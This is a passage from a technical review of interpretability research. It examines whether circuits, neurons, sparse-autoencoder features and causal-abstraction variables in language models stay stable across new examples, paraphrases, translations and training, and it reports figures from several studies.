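For each model and task, they scored every unit separately on each of 1,000 examples. They did this once for components and once for neurons, the thousands of individual units inside each MLP block. They used EAP-IG for the scoring, then repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient differently. Their circuits are sets of units, so the results apply to nodes and not to the edges between them.

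### How often the same parts recur

Each example's circuit *C*ᵢ contains the top 10% of units. The task circuit *S*_P contains every unit that appears in at least a share P of the examples' circuits. Reuse@P is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit:

Reuse@P = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*S*_P ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|

Suppose four prompts give these circuits:

| Prompt | Circuit |
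|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, C, E |
| 3 | A, B, F, G |
| 4 | A, H, I, J |

With P at 50%, the task circuit is A, B and C, because each appears in at least two of the four circuits. It covers three quarters of each of the first two circuits, half of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so Reuse@50%, the average, is 56%. With P at 100%, only A qualifies, and Reuse@100% is 25%.

At P = 50%, median reuse under EAP-IG was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Under RelP, it was 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons. If every circuit were a random tenth of the units, almost no unit would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be close to zero. Neuron reuse of 3.9% is therefore low but still above chance.

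Component reuse falls as the threshold rises. It averaged 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% when a component had to appear in all 1,000 circuits. Neuron reuse was already below 2% at P = 75%.

### Circuits made of features

Li and Subramani then built feature circuits for Gemma-2-2B, using public autoencoders with about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers. They inserted each autoencoder into the model and wrote the residual stream after that layer as

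**x** = **x̂** + **e**

where **x̂** is the vector rebuilt from the features and **e** is the autoencoder's error. They calculated **e** on the original prompt and held it fixed, so the model still gave exactly the same output. They could then score each feature with EAP-IG, or remove it by setting its activation to zero and leaving **e** alone. A feature circuit can't include anything in **e**, which held 6% of the variance at the first layer and as much as 53% at a late one.

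The table compares the three kinds of unit in this model. The last row gives the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when the researchers remove that task's circuit than when they remove another task's.

| | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Average units in a task circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
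| Reuse@50% | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as % of original accuracy | −0.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |

Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Across the other five tasks, reuse averaged about 13% for features and 10% for neurons. At P = 75%, feature reuse was at most 8.4% on any task.

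The candidate features also varied from prompt to prompt, because a feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt. This left 10,700–31,100 candidates per example, and the circuit was the top 10% of those. In contrast, every attention head and MLP block was a candidate each time. Dictionary size seems to matter less, since autoencoders four times as wide gave the same reuse on IOI and the colour task and slightly less on addition.

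These results fit the claim that circuits are more stable than features, but they suggest a different reason. All three columns describe circuits found in the same way on the same prompts. The large difference is between circuits built from units that number in the hundreds and circuits built from units that number in the hundreds of thousands.

### Why large parts look stable

Each MLP block in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons. If two prompts rely on different neurons in the same block, they match when compared by block but not when compared by neuron, even though both comparisons describe the same computation.

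This effect is so strong in Gemma-2-2B that the component score has little meaning. Each circuit has 24 components, and on IOI about 22 of them are MLP blocks, of which the whole model has only 26. If the 22 blocks were chosen at random for each prompt, every block would still appear in about 85% of the circuits, so all 26 would enter the task circuit and reuse would be 22/24, or 92%. The measured range of 91–100% therefore shows that MLP blocks score higher than attention heads, but it is little evidence of whether a task needs particular blocks.

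The evidence of real consistency is better for Llama-3.2-3B. Its addition circuits have 70 components, usually all 28 MLP blocks and 42 of the 672 attention heads. The sizes reported by Li and Subramani imply that about 29 heads appear in at least half of the examples. If the heads were chosen at random, none would appear that often, so the same heads do recur across examples.

Consistency can also be high before a model has learned the task. The team tracked OLMo-2-1B, an open research model, through training. At a 95% threshold, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then declined. Yet accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour task stayed close to chance for most of training. A circuit that recurs in a model that can't do the task is unlikely to be the mechanism for doing it, and may instead consist of parts that process any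 text.

### Parts that every task uses

Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit is specific to its task by removing it, which they did by setting its units to zero, and measuring the accuracy lost on 200 new examples. They compared this loss with the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. If accuracy on addition falls by 60 points without its own circuit and by an average of 30 points without another task's, the specificity gap is 30 points.

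Across the five models, the average gap under EAP-IG was 0.7 points for components and 29.4 for neurons. Under RelP, the gaps were 5.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. Removing a task's own component circuit therefore damaged performance on that task about as much as removing another task's component circuit.

The overlap between circuits for different tasks explains why. Component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 under EAP-IG, and in Gemma the circuits for IOI and Boolean expressions were identical. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except between the easy and hard science questions. Feldhus and colleagues' grading circuits showed a milder form of the component overlap, with different grading tasks sharing as many components as two wordings of the same task.

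In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One of the heads put 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which has no content. Another attended to the tokens that mattered for each task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI. That head is useful and might well remain in the circuit after a paraphrase, but we would learn little from this about how the model picks the right name.

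Feature circuits behaved like neuron circuits on this test too. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the task's own feature circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of accuracy on the colour task and the science questions. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26–31%. Few features recur, but they affect accuracy on those four tasks.

### Do the controls deal with this?

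Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of units from outside it, matched in number and type. This control tests whether the circuit matters more than other parts of the model, but a set of units needed for every task would pass it easily.

The match isn't possible for some component circuits. Gemma-2-2B's addition circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for a random set drawn from outside it. Llama-3.2-3B's addition circuit contains every MLP block. Any random set must therefore consist largely of attention heads, and removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would probably make it worse at any task.

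The comparison between tasks is a better control because it directly tests whether removing other tasks' circuits does the same damage. However, if removing either of two circuits breaks the model completely, the gap will be zero even if each circuit also contains parts that only its own task needs. Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation raised the average gap for components to only 1.6 points under EAP-IG, but losing most of the MLP blocks could break the model under either kind of ablation.

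A further experiment avoids this problem by removing only part of a circuit at a time. For each pair of tasks, the team split the components into those in both circuits and those in only one, and removed each group separately. They used the strictest threshold, so every component had appeared in all 1,000 examples of its task. Removing the shared group did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that one. So the low specificity doesn't come only from breaking the whole model at once.

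Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to it eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. These components were perfectly consistent across examples and fairly specific to addition, a combination Li and Subramani found for no other task at this level. Consistency and specificity therefore strongly tend to trade off in these models, but a component circuit can have both.

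The circuits also depend on the method used to find them. For the same model and task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. RelP's circuits for the two Gemma models had specificity gaps of 13–14 points, compared with about 1 under EAP-IG. Some of the apparent lack of specificity therefore comes from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks.

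### New examples are not new wordings

Li and Subramani varied the examples within each task but did not paraphrase any of them. A new IOI example usually has different names in a similar sentence, whereas a paraphrase keeps the names and rewords the sentence.

Measuring reuse across different prompts could make features look less stable than they would be under paraphrase. A feature for the name "Frodo" should drop out of the circuit when the prompt is about Mary and John, and a feature for magnets should drop out when the science question is about plants. The reuse measure counts both as inconsistency. If a paraphrase keeps Frodo or the magnets, these features are more likely to stay active, although they may still stop activating because of thin margins or absorption.

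The features that recur across examples may be more sensitive to paraphrase. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing the top 10% of each example's features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12–20, cutting its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the prompt's template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

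If so, a paraphrase would tend to replace the features this study counts as stable and keep some it counts as unstable. The conclusion is uncertain because the second test removed between 1,000 and 3,000 features per example, several times as many as the first. Removing 256 of each example's own features would have been a fairer comparison.

For components, by contrast, the fixed format probably makes stability look higher than it would be under paraphrase. Every addition problem has the form "Compute: 47 + 63 =", so a head that relies on the position of the plus sign can recur in all 1,000 examples and still play no role when the question is written in words. Circuits did keep most of their edges when Feldhus and colleagues reworded instructions, but that result can't be inferred from the 88.6%.

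A direct comparison would reword the same prompts and score both circuit components and features on every version. The closest experiments each do only part of this.

### Synonyms in database queries

*TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that comes close. Each prompt contains a request in English and a description of a database table, and the model must write the matching query in SQL, a standard database language. In the basic version, the request uses the table's own names, such as "salary". The synonym version replaces 80% of table names and 50% of column names in the request with synonyms, so the request might ask for "earnings" while the correct query still contains "salary".

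The synonyms also make the task harder. Harrasse and colleagues found that a model trained on the basic version took column names from the request, a shortcut that works only when the request and the table use the same words. With synonyms, the model has to find the matching column in the table. If a circuit changes between the two versions, the cause could therefore be the harder task as well as the new words.

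They studied the effect on a tiny model trained on the synonym version, with two layers of 16 attention heads each. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of its attention layers, picked the most active features at certain tokens, and traced those features back to the heads that contributed most. They then listed the top four heads in each layer for basic prompts and for synonym prompts.

The two lists of four heads were identical in 14 of the 16 pairs compared and differed by a single head in the other two. The pairs cover three levels of difficulty and tokens for table names and sorting instructions. Two random sets of four heads out of 16 would share only one head on average.

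This is good evidence that the important heads survive a change of vocabulary, at least in a very small model trained on such changes. It doesn't show that the features survive, because the published lists are of heads, and two different features can trace back to the same head.

The heads also aren't specific to one job. In the first layer, heads 1, 8 and 10 are on every list, whether the model is reading a table name, writing one or choosing how to sort the results. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that these heads have several functions or that the model uses one mechanism to select parts of the prompt. Either way, the larger models showed the same pattern of stable parts that serve many purposes.

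The comparison is incomplete for patching because the team ran attribution patching with and without synonyms, but the paper shows the resulting edges only for prompts without them. It does compare the heads found by patching with those found through features. In the first layer, the two sets overlapped by 50–87.5%, more than a random baseline in three of four cases. In the fourth, the overlap was 70%, compared with 75% for random heads, so the claim that the two methods consistently agree better than chance is too strong.

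When the team patched single prompts, results varied considerably even between requests of the same kind. For example, four prompts that each asked for the first of three columns gave visibly different patterns. The stable lists of heads, by contrast, summarize many prompts.

### The same component, a different answer

A component can also stay in place when the prompt is reworded but produce a different result. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, a 2026 study of counting errors, gave Llama-3.2-3B five phrasings of one counting instruction, for which the right answer was 10. The model answered 14 with the original phrasing, 8 with two others, and 10 with the remaining two.

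The study estimated the model's running answer by converting the residual stream into a prediction before the last layer. The running answer entering layer 26 was 10 under both the original phrasing and a "how many" phrasing. The MLP block in that layer made a positive contribution under both, 1.75 for the original and 1.06 for "how many", but the model's final answer was 14 for the original and 10 for "how many".

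A comparison that only checks whether this block belongs to both circuits could count the two phrasings as a match, even though they differ in how strongly the block acts and in what reaches it from earlier layers. This example covers only one model and one problem, but the prompts are paraphrases, and it shows that the answer can change while the list of components stays the same.

### Attribution graphs

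The other common way to build a circuit from features is the attribution graph, which describes how a model handles one prompt. It relies on a cross-layer transcoder, a network that replaces the MLP blocks with sparse features, each of which can write to every later layer. In *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), the graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. A feature's influence on an answer is the total weight of all paths from the feature to that answer.

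The main difference from the feature circuits above is that transcoder features stand in for the computation inside the MLP blocks, whereas the autoencoders describe the residual stream between layers. Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended to a particular word. This is a serious gap for a test of paraphrase, since new wording may change which words a head attends to.

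Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, set out to test these graphs on reworded prompts. They used Gemma-2-2B and questions that require two facts, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". For each of 97 subjects, they wrote five prompts with different wordings and the same answer, and extracted a graph for every prompt. They report that the graphs' features overlap well above chance, with these average Jaccard indices:

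| Subject area | Overlap | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 1,225 |
| Products | 0.364 | 91 |
| Books | 0.308 | 210 |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 66 |

These scores compare different subjects, so they don't measure the effect of wording. We can tell from the number of pairs, since fifty states form exactly 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and the other three counts fit pairs of subjects in the same way. So 0.465 is the overlap between the features for Dallas, say, and those for a city in another state. It would be a useful baseline, because two phrasings of the Dallas question should overlap by more than that if wording matters less than the subject.

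Birardi and Paulo report some figures that do seem to compare wordings. In every subject area, the consistency of a feature's activation pattern across versions of a prompt was above 0.90, and a feature peaked on the same token in 85–98% of cases. This suggests that features are fairly stable. But if the figures cover only features that appear in several of the graphs, they leave out those that disappeared when the wording changed, which matter most here.

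Paraphrases play a smaller part in Friedman and Song's experiments. They edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and looked for features whose role in the graph changed. After an edit, the transcoder reproduced the model less well on the edited prompt and its paraphrases, but not on prompts about other subjects. The edit therefore seems to have affected the paraphrases too, though this doesn't establish that the same features changed in each wording. They also released a tool that pools a feature's score over several rephrasings of a fact, which could help show whether they did, but they have not evaluated it.

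## At what level of description should a finding be expected to hold?

Findings about what information a model represents and how its components use it are more likely to survive rewording than findings about which particular heads, edges or features carry out the computation. This is only a tendency, though. One direction in the residual stream kept its effect when the sentences changed from English to Spanish, while the usual account of the IOI algorithm failed on new prompts even though every head in the circuit reappeared.

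### From the rule to the signal

The way GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" can be described at six levels. Each implies something different about what should stay the same under paraphrase:

| Level | Example from IOI | What stability under paraphrase would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Find the repeated name and output the other one | The rule predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes, in every wording |
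| Variable | Which name is repeated, and whether it came first or second | Changing the stored value changes the answer in the same way in every wording |
| Role | Some head copies the remaining name to the output | Some head always does this, though not always the same one |
| Component | Head 9 in layer 9 does the copying | The same head does it every time |
| Edge | That head depends on the output of head 6 in layer 8 | The same connection matters every time |
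| Signal | The output matters along one particular direction | The same direction carries the information every time |

An edge can't stay in a circuit unless the components at both ends do, so edges can't be more stable than components. But stability doesn't have to fall with every step down the table. Different heads can write along the same direction, so a signal can survive when a component doesn't. The same heads can also take part in different algorithms, so the algorithm can change while the components stay the same.

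The same algorithm can also run on different components. Suppose two S-Inhibition Heads can both write a signal that means "avoid the first name". If one wording mainly activates one head and another wording mainly activates the other, the lists of components and edges will differ between wordings, while the variable, the role and the algorithm stay the same.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

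A researcher who claims that two wordings trigger the same algorithm needs a test for whether a network implements a given algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the theory behind the usual test. The test requires a high-level model, which is a small program whose variables stand for concepts, and a map that links each variable to part of the network's internal state.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the test with addition. The program in the example has a variable for the carry, which is 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so if the program computes 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it gives 32 instead of 42.

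The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, which is called an interchange intervention. They run the network on 17 + 25, but replace the part of its state that the map links to the carry with the same part from a run on 30 + 47. If the network now outputs 32, it probably stores the carry there. Ordinary patching shows that a part matters, but this test also checks that the part holds the value it should have under the algorithm.

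Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the program and the network give the same output after the swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the program is an exact abstraction of the network if the score is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower.

The map usually comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the axes of the internal vector and learns which of the new directions can be swapped to produce the predicted outputs. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They instructed the model to say yes only if an item cost between, say, $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price.

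All four candidate programs solve this task perfectly, so their answers alone couldn't show which one Alpaca used. The program that checks the price against the lower limit scored up to 0.90, and the one that checks both limits scored up to 0.86. Alpaca answered 85% of prompts correctly. The program based on the midpoint of the range peaked at 0.70, and the one that stores the range as a single item peaked at 0.72. A random map would give these last two about 0.60.

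They also tested whether the variables survived a change of prompt. A map learned on one price range scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on a range not used to learn it. The score for the two-limit program fell from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put random text in front of the instruction, and it was also 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With the "True" or "False" answers, the pattern changed mainly in the last layers at the final token, which fits the idea of a shared evaluator with separate output parts.

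These changes are close to rewording the instruction, and the variables held up well under them. The variables also seem to persist when the model is wrong. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, the two-limit program still scored up to 0.71, and the best places to make the swap were much the same. So a wrong answer after a paraphrase doesn't necessarily mean the model switched to another algorithm.

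### When a perfect match means nothing

DAS only rotates the internal vector, and this restriction is essential. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map between a network and an algorithm can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions a perfect map exists for any network and any algorithm.

The main assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the state and assign whatever value the algorithm requires, so the map, rather than the network, does the computation.

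Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using non-linear maps to reach 100% interchange accuracy on IOI in language models with random weights. A claim that a model "implements the IOI algorithm" in every wording is therefore uninformative if the map is flexible enough.

The algorithm can also be too loose. "Output the name that occurs once" has no intermediate variables to swap, so it fits any model that gives the right answers.

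Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but could miss variables that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map and an accurate one. But they found that the map needed for a perfect IOI score became simpler during training, so the map's complexity is somewhat informative about the model.

Changing the prompts partly solves this problem. Wu, Geiger and colleagues' search found matches of up to 69% in a model with random weights, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. On the altered prompts, these matches fell to 0%. A map learned on one wording that still works on another is therefore much better evidence than a high score on the first wording alone. This evidence is weaker for non-linear maps, which might learn to recognize several wordings of the same prompt.

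### How well can researchers locate variables?

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of finding the part of the network that holds a variable. The table shows interchange accuracy (%) at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. "Single dimensions" are individual numbers in the internal vector. For single dimensions and SAE features, the method learned which ones to swap.

| Variable | Learned directions (DAS) | Single dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
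|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct choice | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Position of the correct choice | 96 | 76 | 57 | 69 |
| Continent of a city | 84 | 65 | 70 | 64 |
| Carry in addition | 37 | 45 | 46 | 36 |

The letter is easy to find because at some layer the vector contains the model's answer, so swapping the whole vector swaps the answer. The position of the correct choice is a better test because it is an intermediate result. DAS found it almost perfectly, while SAE features did worse than single dimensions.

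DAS has the advantage of using the high-level program to learn its directions. Single dimensions lack that advantage, yet SAE features generally did no better than single dimensions across the benchmark. This matters for comparing circuits with features because, if an autoencoder has no good set of features for a variable, its features may switch on and off with the wording while the variable stays the same. Similarly, features can differ between training runs but span much the same subspace.

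Mueller and colleagues could barely detect the carry. They describe the Gemma results as no better than chance, and the best score in Llama-3.1 8B was 66%. The models may store the carry non-linearly, or may not use one at all. The addition problems also came in six wordings, so a single map had to work for all of them.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition that used the same benchmark. New methods with non-linear steps in their training raised the best score for a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%, but the best score for the carry stayed at 65%. They warn that such expressive methods may find variables that the model doesn't use, so the higher scores need further checks.

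Mueller and colleagues examined the four S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Their program predicts the difference between the two names' logits from two variables, the repeated name and its position. They swapped each variable between prompts that differed in the names, their order or both.

The two variables, position and name, were partly separable. The best assignment of whole heads gave position to three heads and the name to the fourth. Using directions within the heads worked better, with a mean squared error of 1.93 for position and 2.19 for the name. That is a typical error of 1.4–1.5, which is large compared with the average gap of 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' prompts. The two variables are therefore a reasonable but rough summary of what these heads pass on.

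### Same job, different heads

Few studies test these levels under paraphrase, but several compare them under other changes. The harshest is further training, which changes the model itself.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" faded late in training, just as another took over. The model's performance hardly changed.

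To check whether the IOI algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues scored its three steps separately. For one step, they disrupted what the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Mover Heads and measured how much the logit difference fell. They divided this by the fall when they disrupted what all earlier heads send them. If the falls were 1.2 and 2.0, the score would be 60%.

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, even as individual heads gained and lost their roles. Models of up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, with small differences. For example, the larger models' circuits had Duplicate Token Heads, but Pythia-160m's did not.

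This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the components that implement it change. The score's divisor includes every earlier head, so the score would have dropped if a different route had taken over. But a score of 50% leaves half of the effect unexplained, and a second algorithm could be producing that half. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

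Even when a component's role is stable, its effect on the output can differ between models. Copy suppression heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models they mostly lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model choose the correct one.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott distinguishes five ways circuits in two models might correspond. They may have the same function, appear at a similar point in training, sit in similar layers, connect to other parts in similar ways, or have similar weights. A head's number within its layer isn't on the list because a retrained model could have the same kind of head under any number.

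Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained from nine random seeds. These heads emerged at very similar points in training across seeds, and somewhat earlier in larger models. He measured only where the heads attend, so the result doesn't establish what they do for the model.

The distinction is useful here because a paraphrase leaves the model unchanged. If head 9 in layer 9 copies the name under two wordings, the same component is playing the same role, whereas a matching head number in two separately trained models would be a coincidence. Studies across models show that roles can be more stable than components, but components probably change less often under a paraphrase than those studies suggest.

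### The same task in another language

Translation is closer to paraphrase, because the model stays the same while nearly all the words change.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studies subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. Its English sentences have a relative clause between a subject such as "executive" and the verb "has" or "have", and its Spanish sentences are built in the same style. In both languages, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect. It writes the subject's number along a single direction, which neurons in later MLP blocks read. One of those neurons promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

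The direction was found using only English sentences. Adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences switched the model's preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other words among the model's top predictions stayed mostly the same.

So the most concrete level of description survived translation, which contradicts a simple ranking from stable algorithms to unstable signals. The direction probably survived because it represents a variable the task requires. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found it by looking for what varied most in the head's output, which was singular versus plural. Many SAE features, by contrast, respond to particular words or word fragments.

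In two other Gemma models, a different head performed the same function, again along a single direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular ones.

However, the grammar of the sentences was nearly constant. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for English agreement templates with different structures barely overlapped. These results come from different models and methods, but the contrast suggests that sentence structure may matter more than vocabulary.

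Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They gave the models a verb and a pronoun and asked for the present-tense form. They then computed a patching score for every attention head and compared the scores between languages. The important heads were more similar between two languages whose verbs change with the subject than between one such language and one whose verbs do not.

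English falls in between, since "speak" changes form only in "she speaks". Its important heads resembled those of the other languages more closely in these cases. This suggests that a finding carries over when the model has to perform the same operation, and that belonging to the same named task is not enough.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The languages shared components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The differences increased with the languages' distance in syntax (correlation 0.83) and ancestry (0.88). These correlations are tentative because four languages give only six pairs.

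The circuits grouped first by the order of the two names and only then by language. Reordering "John and Mary" to "Mary and John" therefore changed the circuit more than translating the whole sentence did.

The two results on signals are compatible, because a circuit can have many language-specific signals and still pass its result along a direction the languages share. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested one important direction at the end of the computation, while Franco and colleagues counted all the signals in the circuit, including those that recognize words and sentence structure early on.

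### When the algorithm doesn't hold either

A more abstract description helps only if the model uses the same algorithm for both wordings. When Nainani and colleagues repeated both names, all the components of the IOI circuit reappeared, but the algorithm of suppressing the repeated name no longer predicted the model's answers.

The rule survives only if it specifies beforehand what the model will do when both names are repeated. Revising it to fit the new prompts after each unexpected result doesn't count as survival.

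Stability can also be easy to achieve when the description is coarse. Gidi and colleagues compared how heads that were important in two languages divided their attention among the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else. The average similarity was about 0.93, which they interpret as a sign of shared roles.

But most of the attention went to "everything else" in every language. On average, important heads gave 29% to the pronoun in languages with agreement and 18% in those without, a difference that Gidi and colleagues describe as stark. Yet the cosine similarity between these two average profiles is still 0.98. With only three categories, a score of 0.93 is weak evidence that two heads do the same thing. Component circuits have a similar weakness, since the most consistent ones are often the least specific to their task.

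The name-order split in GPT-2 small is the hardest case to classify. If the model uses different cues for the two orders, as Franco and colleagues argue, then the description "find the repeated name and output the other one" fits both orders only because it omits how the model does this.

The difference could also come from a single variable with two values. That would explain why the signals reaching head 9 in layer 9 point in partly opposite directions, since one would mean "the repeated name came first" and the other "the repeated name came second". Mueller and colleagues had some success swapping a position variable between prompts with different name orders, which favours this explanation, although their fit was rough.

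A more direct test would take the signal entering this head in a prompt with one order and copy only that signal into a prompt with the other order. If the two orders share a position variable, the head should then attend to the wrong name, whichever order the signal is copied from and in all 15 wordings. If they use different cues, the copied signal should often have little effect, and the two orders would need separate explanations even at the level of variables.

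## What makes a finding hold up better under rewording?

No method so far makes a circuit or a feature insensitive to wording. Better scoring reduces the noise in the search for circuits, and formal proofs cover only changes much smaller than a paraphrase. The extra training term for TopK autoencoders kept more features active on paraphrases, but it also made those features fire more often on unrelated text. Researchers therefore still have to test new findings on new wordings.

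### Better scores for edges

EAP-IG and CEAP, the refinement by Wu and colleagues, both move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *n* small steps. At each step, they measure how sensitive the output is to an activation. Call the activation's successive values *a*₀ to *a*ₙ and the sensitivities *g*₀ to *g*ₙ₋₁. The two methods combine them differently:

EAP-IG: (*a*ₙ − *a*₀) · (*g*₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ₋₁) / *n*

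CEAP: *g*₀(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + *g*₁(*a*₂ − *a*₁) + … + *g*ₙ₋₁(*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁)

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the output's average sensitivity to it. CEAP multiplies the change at each step by the sensitivity at that step and adds the results, which gives a quantity called conductance. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 0 to 1 over two steps, with sensitivities of 4 and 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, while CEAP gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Zero is the better answer because the activation changed only after the output had stopped responding to it.

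Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the output. Integrated gradients can get the order wrong. In the paper's counterexample, patching one branch changes the output by 2/3 and patching another changes it by 1, yet integrated gradients give the first branch a score about 11% higher. The proof doesn't extend to whole networks, where branches interact.

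CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they were not consistently more faithful.

This gain is only in stability under resampling, because the team ran the comparison separately for each template. CEAP also produced the two nearly disjoint groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small, so better scoring does not remove the differences between templates and may make them easier to see.

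### Sorting the prompts first

If templates use different circuits, averaging over them could produce a circuit that works on all of them without describing any one mechanism. Rai and colleagues created an extreme case by pooling addition problems with a task in which the model is given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must name what box D contains.

A circuit's high score across several templates is weak evidence that the templates share a mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks evidently need different parts of the model. Yet one circuit found on the pooled prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the circuits found on each task alone. About 98% of the pooled circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the separate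 circuits.

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to score the edges for each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and search for one circuit per group. The resulting circuits differed in which prompts they worked on, although Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses rather than established mechanisms. Grouping could show which wordings a circuit covers, but it doesn't make any circuit more stable. It also relies on scores from single prompts, which are noisy.

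### Sparser models

A different approach is to train a weight-sparse transformer, in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that the model has less room for separate circuits. Leo Gao and colleagues had found that such models use smaller circuits for a task, which raised the hope that sparsity forces a model to merge its circuits for different templates.

Wu and colleagues tested this on Gao's models, which write computer code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it must continue correctly after "else" or "elif" in a Python program. For each prompt, they kept the top 5.2% of edges, then measured the average overlap between circuits from different templates:

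| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Ordinary dense model | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. However, overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose, by about as much as overlap on the quotation task. The sparser models may reuse the same parts across tasks, which would raise overlap without merging any algorithms.

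The dense model in the last row is the closest match in test loss to the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights. Its circuits overlapped more than the sparse model's did on one task and equally on the other, so the rise among sparse models doesn't show that sparsity helps compared with ordinary training.

Limiting how many units can be active at once lowered the overlap. In one such version of the 3.7-million-weight model, it fell to 0.257 on quotation marks and 0.329 on "else" or "elif". Part of this drop could come from the measurement, since CEAP can't capture the sudden jumps when a unit switches on or off.

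### What a proof can cover

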